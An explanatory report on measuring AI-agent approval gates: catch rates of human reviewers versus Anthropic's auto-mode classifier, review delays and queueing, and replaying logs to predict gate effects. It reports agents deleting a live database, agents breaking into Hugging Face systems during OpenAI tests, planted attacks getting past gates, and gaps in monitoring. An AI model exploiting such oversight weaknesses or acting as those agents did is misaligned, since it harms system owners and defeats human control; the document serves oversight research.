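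The largest published seeded test of permission prompts is part of Anthropic's August 2026 case for making auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode was also tested on the same commands.

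The testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Subtraction gives the number that both blocked (137) and the number that both allowed.

| | Auto mode refused | Auto mode approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
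| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the harmful requests (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%) and auto mode caught 89.0% (86.9% to 90.7%), a difference of 75 percentage points (73 to 78). These intervals treat every prompt as a separate case. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 prompts repeated a few dozen commands, the interval for auto mode should be wider, but no plausible widening would close the gap.

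The table also shows that a second reviewer might add little. If a block from either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. People caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so some commands were probably hard for both.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, and one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

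The experiment doesn't isolate fatigue, however. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment couldn't show whether any individual got worse. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and it gives no counts for the early and late groups, so neither rate has a confidence interval. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection to attention that fades over time. In those terms, a real decline could mean that tired reviewers become worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to refuse.

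The false-block rate would help to separate these causes, but Anthropic doesn't report it for this experiment. The testers' d′ was about 1.2 if they also refused 1% of ordinary prompts, but zero if they refused 13.6%, in which case their 143 catches were no better than random clicking. Auto mode's low false-block rate comes from an earlier test on Anthropic employees' traffic, so it doesn't supply the missing rate for this experiment.

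The artificial setting could bias the human result in either direction. Approving a destructive command does little harm in somebody else's test environment, so the testers had less reason to be careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. But they may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated and worked for only one session, while many programmers answer prompts for months. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a particular team would perform, but it is good evidence that professionals can miss most of the dangerous commands they are shown.

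Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. Having a vendor record the decisions guards against some errors, but it doesn't prevent a choice of commands that suits the classifier, and the company's article does not list them. The 89% is also higher than auto mode's catch rate in other tests, which was 83% on Anthropic's own 52 real cases, 46% on Yang and colleagues' vague requests and 19% on those of Ji and colleagues. Versions of the product differ between these tests, but so does the difficulty of the cases. (Anthropic's separate comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode, but it concerns outcomes, not catch rates.)

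Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if people read such requests more carefully than the testers read theirs. A company that follows it should test the people who approve those changes by planting harmful requests among the real ones.

### Retesting an automated reviewer after a fix

When an automated reviewer improves between tests, its developer may have fixed only the cases the developer had seen. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by working with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo retested auto mode on other attacks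 that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence than the 7%, which includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the reported changes imply a miss rate of about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%), which is still a clear improvement. But Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the retest, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests overall. Anthropic also warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The 7% can't be compared with the testers' 86% either, because no person reviewed these attacks.

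### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

A far larger set of human decisions comes from a 60-second browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. In August 2026, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covered more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats.

The headline figure is too uncertain to use as a catch rate. It is based on a "mean accuracy" of 66.3%, which the article doesn't define. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right. In that case, the average player did no better than someone who approved everything, because 66% of the commands were harmless. If accuracy instead means the share of threats refused, the headline is correct, but a player who denied everything would score 100%. The miss rates for the four types of threat range from 11.7% to 35.0%, so an overall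 miss rate of one in three would require nearly all the threats to come from the two types missed most often, unless averaging by player changes the result.

scalex.dev gives a clearer measure elsewhere in the article. It reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About four in ten of the perfect catch rates therefore came with heavy overblocking.

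In the discussion that launched the game, Wirbelwind's *Show HN*, one player reported that denying every request as fast as possible earned the "security-conscious engineer" badge. The game's author then changed the scoring and gave the strategy its own title. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* mentions other players who sent invented scores straight to the server, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute.

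Players also disputed which commands were harmful. One command pointed a package manager at a company's internal server. When a player objected that this could be risky, Wirbelwind agreed to move it into a threat category. The later statistics still list it as harmless and show that players blocked it 59% of the time. When more than half of the reviewers disagree with a label, the label may be wrong, or the prompt may leave out something they need to know.

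Comparisons between commands are more reliable, because all players faced the same time limit and rules. scalex.dev found that players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 64.7% of requests to run one familiar-looking script, even though the script's suspicious contents were shown above the prompt. Players seem to have done much better overall than Anthropic's testers. That fits the research on rare targets, since players expected threats and one in every three commands was a threat, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap this explains.

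### Does the form of the question matter?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but neither rate measures how often reviewers catch harmful requests. A user may reject a safe plan because it is incomplete or because another approach looks better.

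Other evidence suggests that attention depends on what people are reviewing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The answers were self-reported and the sample wasn't representative, but a general lack of care probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same people reviewed code carefully.

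Part of the difference may be that reviewers can read the code, while an approval prompt often leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, and a short command can run a long script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products explain the risk in the prompt, preview each change to a file, or let users approve a whole plan instead of separate steps. But the agent may do something the plan didn't mention, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

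People may respond differently to identically worded prompts depending on whether they set rules beforehand. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants who decided on every action approved 40%. The group with rules had the higher approval rate for all seven actions. But they saw only the actions they had marked "ask", so the two groups weren't deciding on the same mix, and the rules may not have caused the difference.

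A seeded test could settle whether reviewers catch more harmful steps when they see them inside a plan than in separate prompts. The evaluator would randomly assign half of the reviewers to see a harmful step inside a plan and the other half to see the same step in a separate prompt. Each group would also review harmless steps presented the same way, to show whether reviewers of plans recognise more harm or just refuse more often.

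### When people do catch errors

Human reviewers can catch harmful requests, despite the poor results with permission prompts. In the incidents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its 2026 *Incident Report*, a human reviewer refused malicious code from an AI agent, although the institute calls the margin narrow in several cases.

An older and more systematic example comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault, discovered later, gave some cases the wrong score. This created a natural seeded test, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analyzes. Nobody had warned the workers about the wrong scores, and they were deciding real cases.

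The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference is modest, and workers still accepted most of the wrong marks.

Workers did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the tool would have scored higher had it been working properly, compared with around 30% of the rest. A miscalculated score isn't the same as a wrong judgement about a child, but the results of the investigations supported the workers' choices. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

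De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The workers heard the call itself and could look up the county's original records, which the fault had not affected. They had time to do so, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The study used past decisions, so it could not test these conditions separately. An evaluator of an AI gate could test access to information first, by showing only half of the reviewers the files affected by each command and comparing the two groups' catch rates and false blocks.

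## Measuring whether approval comes in time

The evaluator has to measure the decision delay to find out what share of refusals come in time. A single average is of little use because delays have different causes and remedies. The company needs better notifications if requests wait an hour because nobody saw the notification, but it needs more reviewers or fewer requests if they wait because 40 others are ahead of them.

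### The parts of a decision delay

| Part | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent submits a request, or an alarm goes off | A reviewer sees the notification |
| Queueing | The reviewer sees the notification | The reviewer opens the request |
| Reading | The reviewer opens the request | The reviewer has read what matters |
| Deciding | The reviewer has read what matters | The reviewer approves or refuses |
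| Enforcing | The reviewer approves or refuses | The action runs, or the system has stopped it |

A log usually can't separate reading from deciding, since both happen in the reviewer's head. So the evaluator records when a request is submitted, acknowledged and opened, when the reviewer decides, and when the decision takes effect. For an alarm, the evaluator also needs to know when the harm occurred.

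Many systems don't record when a reviewer first opens a request, but Utah's electronic system for search warrants does. It records, to the second, when a police officer submits an application, when a judge first opens it and when the judge decides. Without the opening time, it would be impossible to distinguish a judge who read an application for an hour from one who opened it after 57 minutes and read it for three.

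The time an action took effect should come from the system where the action happens. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent whose display once showed an order's submission time, 16:27 on a Monday, as if the trade had gone through. The trade took place at 9:34 the next morning. The agent's journal also once listed orders as submitted when the broker had never created them.

### Held actions and running ones

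Delay at a gate that holds the action can also make an approval stale, because the situation may change between the request and the decision. While building AllPath, its developers found that approving an old proposal could have silently undone a newer change that tightened a limit on losses. The system now compares the current file with the version the agent worked from and blocks the proposal if even one character differs. It also recalculates what an approval would change each time the operator opens the request, and its approval links expire after 24 hours.

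An evaluator can check for stale approvals by recording the target's state when approval is requested and again when the action is executed. Approvals are at risk if something relevant changed in between, and the evaluator can report what share of all approvals these make up. Showing the reviewer a sample of the at-risk approvals again, with current information, would reveal how many the reviewer still supports.

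When people halt an agent only after an alarm, it keeps working until they respond and can do harm in the meantime. Sometimes nobody could respond fast enough. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software firm, in a single call to the firm's cloud provider. Only a gate that held the call before it ran could have stopped the deletion.

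### The probability that a halt comes in time

For an alarm, timeliness is the probability that the halt takes effect before the harm occurs. The time to the halt and the time to the harm must start from the same moment, here the alarm. If the harm occurs before the alarm, the halt counts as late.

Suppose that harm arrives 20 minutes after the alarm on average and that a halt always takes 30 minutes. Some of the halts will still be in time, because some harms take longer than average. If the time to harm follows an exponential distribution, harm that hasn't happened yet is equally likely in every coming minute, however long the agent has been running. The probability that a halt after *d* minutes is in time is then:

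**share of halts in time = e^(−d/20)**

A halt that takes 30 minutes would come in time with probability e^(−1.5), or about 22%. A 10-minute halt would raise that to 61%, and reaching 90% would require a halt in about two minutes.

The result depends heavily on the exponential assumption. If harm always took exactly 20 minutes, a 30-minute halt would never be in time and a 19-minute halt always would. The result also depends on how much halt times vary. If they too were exponentially distributed, with an average of 30 minutes, 40% of halts would be in time instead of 22%. Short halts would often finish before the harm, and long ones would add few failures because a 30-minute halt is usually too late already. The evaluator should therefore measure the distribution of both times, not just their averages, and can do so by timing halts in unannounced drills and harm in attacks run in an isolated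 test environment.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes a stricter test that compares the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed to raise the alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload. This makes sense when a single failure would be unacceptable, but the shortest time tends to fall as the evaluator observes more harms. With 100 harms from the distribution above, the shortest would average 12 seconds, so almost any halt that waits for a person would fail the test.

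Any measure of whether approval comes in time must include alarms that never lead to a halt. In Raftari's reconstruction of OpenAI's 2026 security tests, monitoring detected agents scanning for open network ports on 27 June, but nobody stopped the evaluation. After a later outage, staff removed the compromised software and revoked credentials, and then the tests resumed. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. An average over completed halts would leave out the June alarm, the clearest failure in the record.

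### How a queue grows near capacity

A reviewer who needs five minutes per request can handle 12 an hour, but even 11 requests an hour cause a lot of delay.

Let μ be the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour, λ the number that arrive, and W the average time in hours from arrival to decision. The average number of requests waiting or under review is λW, a result known as Little's law. If requests arrive at random, a new one finds that many ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new one, which gives:

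**W = (λW + 1) / μ, and therefore W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

The table shows this for a capacity of 12 requests an hour. The last column holds if alarms wait in the same queue, the reviewer's decision stops the agent at once, and harm again takes 20 minutes on average.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to decision | Undecided after an hour | Halts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
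| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 14% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 37% | 25% |
| 11.8 | 98% | 5 hours | 82% | 6% |

At 12 or more requests an hour, the queue keeps growing and has no stable average. An evaluator who measures delays in a quiet month could therefore badly underestimate the delays in a slightly busier one.

The formula assumes that one reviewer works without breaks, takes requests in order and decides every request. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times are exponentially distributed, and that the queue has been running long enough for the average delay to settle. At 11.8 requests an hour, this takes weeks of continuous work, so delays would be much shorter than five hours if the reviewer cleared the queue every evening.

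*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which waiting grows with both the average review time and the variation in review times. At 10 requests an hour, the average time to decision would be 17.5 minutes if every review took exactly five minutes. It would be 67.5 minutes if the average review still took five minutes but the standard deviation were ten minutes, as could happen when most requests are trivial and a few take an hour. The paper also shows, in a mathematical model, that it is rational for reviewers to check less carefully when a queue builds up, because every extra minute on one task delays all the others. The delay could therefore stay stable while the catch rate falls, so seeded tests should include the busiest hours.

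A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what happens when requests don't arrive independently. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the surge began at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

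Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so not every stop reflects a late approval. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, notes that some stuck cars blocked others. One late answer could therefore cause further delays, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

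The outage is also an exception to the rule that delay at a holding gate only means lost work. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. When waiting is dangerous, the evaluator also has to count the harm from held actions. AllPath's designers exempted closing an options position from its spending limits because being trapped in one is a risk.

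### Timeouts and emergency approvals

Many gates limit how long a request can wait for review, and the effect depends on what happens when the time runs out. Suppose the limit is one hour, the action then goes ahead by default, and the reviewer still works through the expired requests. If the reviewer would catch 90% of harmful requests given time, the gate stops 78% of them at 10 requests an hour, 57% at 11 and 16% at 11.8. If the gate refuses by default, no harmful action goes ahead while the agent waits, but harmless requests that expire become false blocks. Harmful requests that expire look like catches, even though nobody recognised them as harmful.

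Timeouts also distort the measured delay because they remove the longest waits from the record. At 11.8 requests an hour, decisions made within the one-hour limit would have taken 29 minutes on average, compared with five hours for all requests. A dashboard that averaged only those decisions would show a delay that hardly changed as the gate failed. The evaluator should report how many requests a person decided and how many timed out, and should keep the expired requests in the data as delays of "more than an hour".

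Requiring reviewers to finish, by a deadline, every case they have accepted overloads them if the institution underestimates how long the cases will take. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total time they spend per week instead. The cap prevents this overload and protects the quality of each review, but it doesn't shorten the queue. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend slowing the flow of requests, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds capacity. They would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

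Emergency approvals can make a gate look faster without speeding up most requests. Moving an urgent request to the front of the queue makes the others wait longer, and the average wait across all requests stays the same if urgent reviews take as long as ordinary ones. If the action runs before the review, the gate no longer covers that action, however quickly approval follows. The evaluator should report emergency cases separately and have someone review a sample afterwards to find out how many an ordinary reviewer would have refused.

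Waymo's changes after the power cut raise the same issue. The company can now tell its cars that an area is blacked out, so they request confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue in the next outage, but the cars will also make more crossings without a person's approval. An evaluation would need to check those crossings as well as the response times.

### AllPath: from a nightly loop to the next morning

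The AllPath study, from October 2026, is a rare study of a working agent both with and without human approval. The agent trades at live market prices in an account that holds no real money. Each night, after the market closes, it reviews the day and may propose changes to its own trading rules.

From 11 to 27 August, every such change needed the operator's approval, which Zhang says turned a nightly loop into "a next-morning loop". The agent proposed six changes, and the operator approved four and vetoed two. The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes, and the slowest, which spanned a weekend, took 80.7 hours.

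Whether that is too slow depends on when a change first matters. A decision at breakfast is early enough if the market is still closed, and Zhang considers the delay acceptable for changes to long-term strategy. For this gate, the share of decisions made before the market next opens would be a better measure than the number of hours they take.

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the agent's nightly changes took effect without approval if they passed automatic checks. All 56 passed and took effect within about two minutes. The operator still had to approve changes that came out of conversations with the agent. Of those 57 proposals, the operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three.

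The two vetoes show that a person can object to something the automatic checks allow. In both cases the agent proposed buying at close to the market price after a rise. The proposals broke no rule, but the operator believed that chip makers' shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. The proposals did not mention that belief.

The two vetoes show little else. Two out of six is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 78%. The study doesn't establish that either veto was right, and Zhang reports no trading returns because the period was too short for them to mean much. The operator, who is also the study's first author, recorded the reason for the vetoes about two weeks after the second one. The one rejection among the later conversational proposals can't serve as a comparison, because the operator had helped shape those proposals before they reached the gate. Market conditions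 also changed between the two periods.

The automatic changes provide better evidence about timing. They added 19 new trading rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang interprets this as oversight happening later instead of disappearing. If so, the delay grew from hours to about a week, and the rules were active in the meantime. But a removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator may have restructured a strategy for other reasons. The removals also weren't all independent. Four of them involved the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies in one night and the operator removed from all four eight days later.

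### What a very short review shows

Logged review times are easy to collect, and they can sometimes prove that a reviewer didn't read a request, because the time was too short to read it. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the request, since it may include time spent on other things.

In an extreme example, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed denials for claims that an algorithm had flagged because the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that average, at most one claim in 500 could have had a ten-minute review. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one doctor described submitting 50 denials in 10 seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete"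 and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them.

If the figures are right, almost none of the cases were read individually. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong, since a simple rule can be correct without a doctor's help. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials that customers appealed were reversed. But Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, and those with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 95%. A federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the denials to proceed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), but that decision didn't settle the facts.

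Longer reviews are harder to interpret. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports that Utah judges approved 93% of warrant applications on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. The length of an application barely predicted how long a judge spent on it, which de Figueiredo, one of the researchers, takes as a sign of perfunctory reading.

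A judge who spent three minutes on a typical approved application could have read all the facts of the case, but probably not the whole document. The median approved application had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read, and the facts made up only about half of it. Judges spent a median of about seven minutes on applications they denied and under three on those they approved. They may have skimmed until something looked wrong and then slowed down, but denials may also have taken longer because judges had to give a reason.

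Most agent requests are far shorter than a warrant application. A person can read a 12-word command in three seconds, and an experienced programmer recognises a routine one faster. A two-second approval is therefore weak evidence of carelessness when the command lists the files in a folder, but strong evidence when it runs a 300-line script that the reviewer never opened.

An evaluator can set a minimum time for each type of request, based on the least a reviewer would have to read to make the decision. The share of decisions made in less than that time is a lower bound on the share made without adequate reading. To find out whether more time would help, the company could disable the approve button for ten seconds on a random half of requests and compare how often reviewers catch the seeded cases in each half. Comparing fast decisions with slow ones would be misleading, because reviewers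 spend longer on requests that are harder to judge.

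## Predicting a gate's effect from existing logs

Catch rates and decision delays describe a gate that is already running. A company that wants to add a gate, or make one stricter, often has only logs of sessions that ran without the change. Trying the change in live use exposes users to the risk under study, and new tests cost money and may not resemble ordinary work. The framework in *agent-risk*, from October 2026, sets out how much a company can learn from those logs and which questions need new runs.

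### Stopping gates and retry gates

How much we can learn from the logs depends on what happens after the gate refuses an action. A stopping gate ends the session at the first refusal, while a retry gate lets the agent try something else.

Claude Code's auto mode is a retry gate. According to Anthropic, each refusal returns to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, not a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends. A false block therefore does little harm, because it normally leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

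It also makes the gate's effect harder to predict. The miss and false-block rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode are for single decisions and don't depend on what the agent does next. Anthropic says that after a block, the agent "usually finds a safer way to proceed" or asks the user. The cases where it does neither matter most to an evaluator, and a log made without the gate contains none of them.

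### Replaying a recorded session

In a replay, the evaluator applies the new gate's rule to each recorded action in turn, without running anything, until the gate would first have acted. *agent-risk* illustrates this with a made-up session of four actions. A monitor, a second AI model that rates how risky each action looks, scored them 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The session had no gate, so all four actions ran. The proposed gate refuses any action that scores above 0.94.

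That gate would have allowed the first two actions and refused the third, so the session would have been unchanged until the refusal. If no action had scored above 0.94, the gate would not have changed the session at all, and the outcome would have been the one recorded in the log.

Suppose the proposed gate is a stopping gate, and the log records only that the session caused harm at some point. The gate would have prevented harm caused by the fourth action but acted too late to prevent harm caused by the second. The log entry is the same in either case, so it can't show whether the gate would have helped. Collecting more sessions doesn't solve the problem, because the new entries also omit which action caused the harm.

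Knowing when harms occurred can change whether a company accepts a gate. The researchers replayed a stopping gate over 1,000 sessions of an agent working in a sandbox. Because their log recorded when each harm occurred, they could count 39 sessions in which harm would have happened despite the gate. Without the timing, they would have had to allow for as many as 94, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate would have been 11.1% instead of 5.1%. A company with a 10% limit would then have rejected the gate, even though the gate met that limit.

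An evaluator can sometimes recover the timing of harm later. In a simulated airline booking system, the database's state depended only on the agent's recorded calls, so the researchers reconstructed the timing in all 1,200 sessions by rerunning their harm checker on those calls.

If the proposed gate is a retry gate, better timing isn't enough to predict its effect. The agent in the four-action session would have read a refusal of its third action and then done something else. We can't tell what it would have done from the recorded fourth action, because the agent chose that action after the third had gone through.

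### The three parts of a prediction

Every recorded session falls into one of three groups. The gate changes nothing, it stops the session, or it refuses an action and the agent carries on. The predicted harm is the sum over the groups:

**H = U + S + R**

H is the share of all sessions that would involve harm with the gate in place, and the other three terms are also shares of all sessions:

- U covers harmful sessions that the gate leaves unchanged. The evaluator reads this share directly from the log.
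- S covers sessions that the gate stops but that involve harm anyway. The log supplies the harm that came before the stop, if it records timing, and the evaluator has to state what happens afterwards.
- R covers harmful sessions in which the agent continues after a refusal. The log supplies only the harm that came before the refusal.

A log made without the gate contains no stops, so the researchers had to assume what follows one. They assumed that a stopped session fails its task, keeps any harm already done and causes no more. That may be too optimistic, because a user whose agent stops halfway might finish the job by hand and make the same mistake. The gate would have stopped 372 of the 1,000 sessions before any harm occurred. If a fraction *p* of those later led to harm, the total harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × *p*, which stays below 10% only if *p* is below about 16%.

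In 1,000 live sessions with this gate, 3.0% involved harm, close to the predicted 3.9%. In the airline system, replay predicted 555 harmful sessions out of 1,200, and the live gate produced 554. Both results support the replay method, but not the assumption about what follows a stop, because the live sessions also ended when the gate stopped them.

Replay also works in only one direction. An evaluator can use logs from a permissive gate to predict the effect of a stricter one. But if the current gate refuses every deletion, the logs don't show what those deletions would have done, so the evaluator can't judge a looser gate by replay alone.

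### Two assumptions behind replay

Replay assumes that nothing except the gate has changed since the company made the log, including the model, the tools, the users and the technical settings. A vendor that updates a model without changing its name breaks this assumption, and the company may not notice.

The researchers reran an agent's decisions from 99 logged sessions with the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced all 99 sessions, but only two after a change to the low-level code that runs it and only one after a change in numerical precision. A different model reproduced none. These results show that a company can't replay its old logs to predict what a new model will do. They don't show that the harm rate changed, because a session can take a different path and still end the same way.

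The other assumption is that the agent does not anticipate the gate. It may react to a refusal, but until it receives one, it has to behave as it did without the gate. An agent told about the gate in its instructions may behave differently from the start.

To test this, the researchers ran 400 tasks under three conditions: without a gate, with an unannounced stopping gate, and with the same gate announced in the prompt. The unannounced gate stopped 153 sessions, which was consistent with the replay estimate. The announced gate stopped 181, or 7 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), although a warning might have been expected to reduce stops by making the agent more careful. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 sessions under each condition, so the extra stops had no visible benefit.

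The experiment doesn't prove that the agent was anticipating the gate, since the longer prompt could have caused the difference in some other way. Either way, a company that plans to tell its agents about a gate needs test sessions in which the agents have been told.

### Worst-case bounds

When the log can't supply part of a sum, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the total could take. Suppose a company replays a retry gate over 1,000 sessions:

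| Group | Sessions | Harm recorded before any refusal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate changes nothing | 800 | 40 | 0 |
| Gate refuses an action and the agent continues | 200 | 20 | 180 |

If none of the 180 unknown sessions would lead to harm, the total is 60 sessions, or 6%. If all of them would, the total is 240, or 24%. Without further testing, the company can tell that these sessions would meet a limit of 25% and fail a limit of 5%. For a limit between 6% and 24%, it needs more evidence.

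It doesn't have to find out what would happen in all 180 sessions. If it reruns a random 50 of them from the point of refusal and 5 end in harm, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 33 of the 180 would. The worst case for the 1,000 sessions then falls from 24% to 9.3%. (A claim about future sessions would need a further allowance, because the 1,000 are themselves a sample.)

The bounds widen as sessions get longer because each action gives the gate another chance to intervene. In a log of 600 sessions with up to 40 actions each, the researchers' retry gate would have left 77% of sessions unchanged after the first action but only 57% by the end. The final bounds on harm were 4% and 47%. For a stopping gate on the same log, the estimate was 4.3%, or 6.7% if every session with an unknown outcome was harmful.

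Better analysis of the same logs can't remove the gap. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical systems that have identical logs and monitor accuracy. After a refusal, one system ends safely and the other attempts a new violation. An evaluator who has only the logs and the monitor's scores cannot tell which system the company is running.

Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks containing planted attacks, with and without a gate. A strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate on. A lighter gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate on, a net reduction of 7 that could easily be chance. An evaluator could have identified the 29 from ungated logs, but not the 22. Ray attributes the new attacks to the gate's influence on the agent's later behaviour. Some of them may just reflect variation between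 runs, unless the agent behaves identically whenever it repeats a task.

### Rerunning only the blocked sessions

The largest experiment in *agent-risk* tested whether reruns can narrow the bounds enough for a decision. An agent ran 7,200 sessions of command-line tasks in a sandbox without a gate. Harm meant breaking any of four rules, which prohibited network access, changes to files outside the agent's working folders, destructive commands outside those folders, and attempts to gain extra privileges.

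The researchers used this single log to evaluate two retry gates that differed only in their thresholds. Gate 1 would have refused something in 14% of sessions, and the stricter gate 2 in 41%. The approval rule, mentioned earlier, required harm of at most 25% and task success of at least 37%, each with 95% confidence.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
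| Harm, log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from log plus reruns | Declined | Approved |
| Decision from live sessions | Declined | Approved |

The 25% limit falls inside both sets of bounds, so the log alone wasn't enough to make either decision. An agent could produce the lower figure by giving up after its first refusal, or the upper one by breaking a rule whenever it had a step left.

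The researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before every action that the monitor scored above a low threshold. For each session that a gate would have interrupted, they restored the copy, refused the action and let the agent continue. They finalized their predictions before looking at any live results.

Gate 2, for example, left 4,271 of the 7,200 sessions unchanged, and 387 of those involved harm. In another 92 sessions, the refusal came at the last permitted step, so the agent could do nothing more, and 23 of these had already involved harm. In the remaining 2,837, the agent continued after the refusal, and 730 involved harm before or after it. The total is 387 + 23 + 730 = 1,140 sessions with harm, or 15.8% of the 7,200.

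Both predictions were within 1.5 percentage points of the live result, the margin that the researchers had set. Three shortcuts that avoid reruns all missed it:

| Shortcut | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every refusal as the end of the session | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Delete the refused actions and keep the rest of the session | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Live harm, for comparison | 28.8% | 16.5% |

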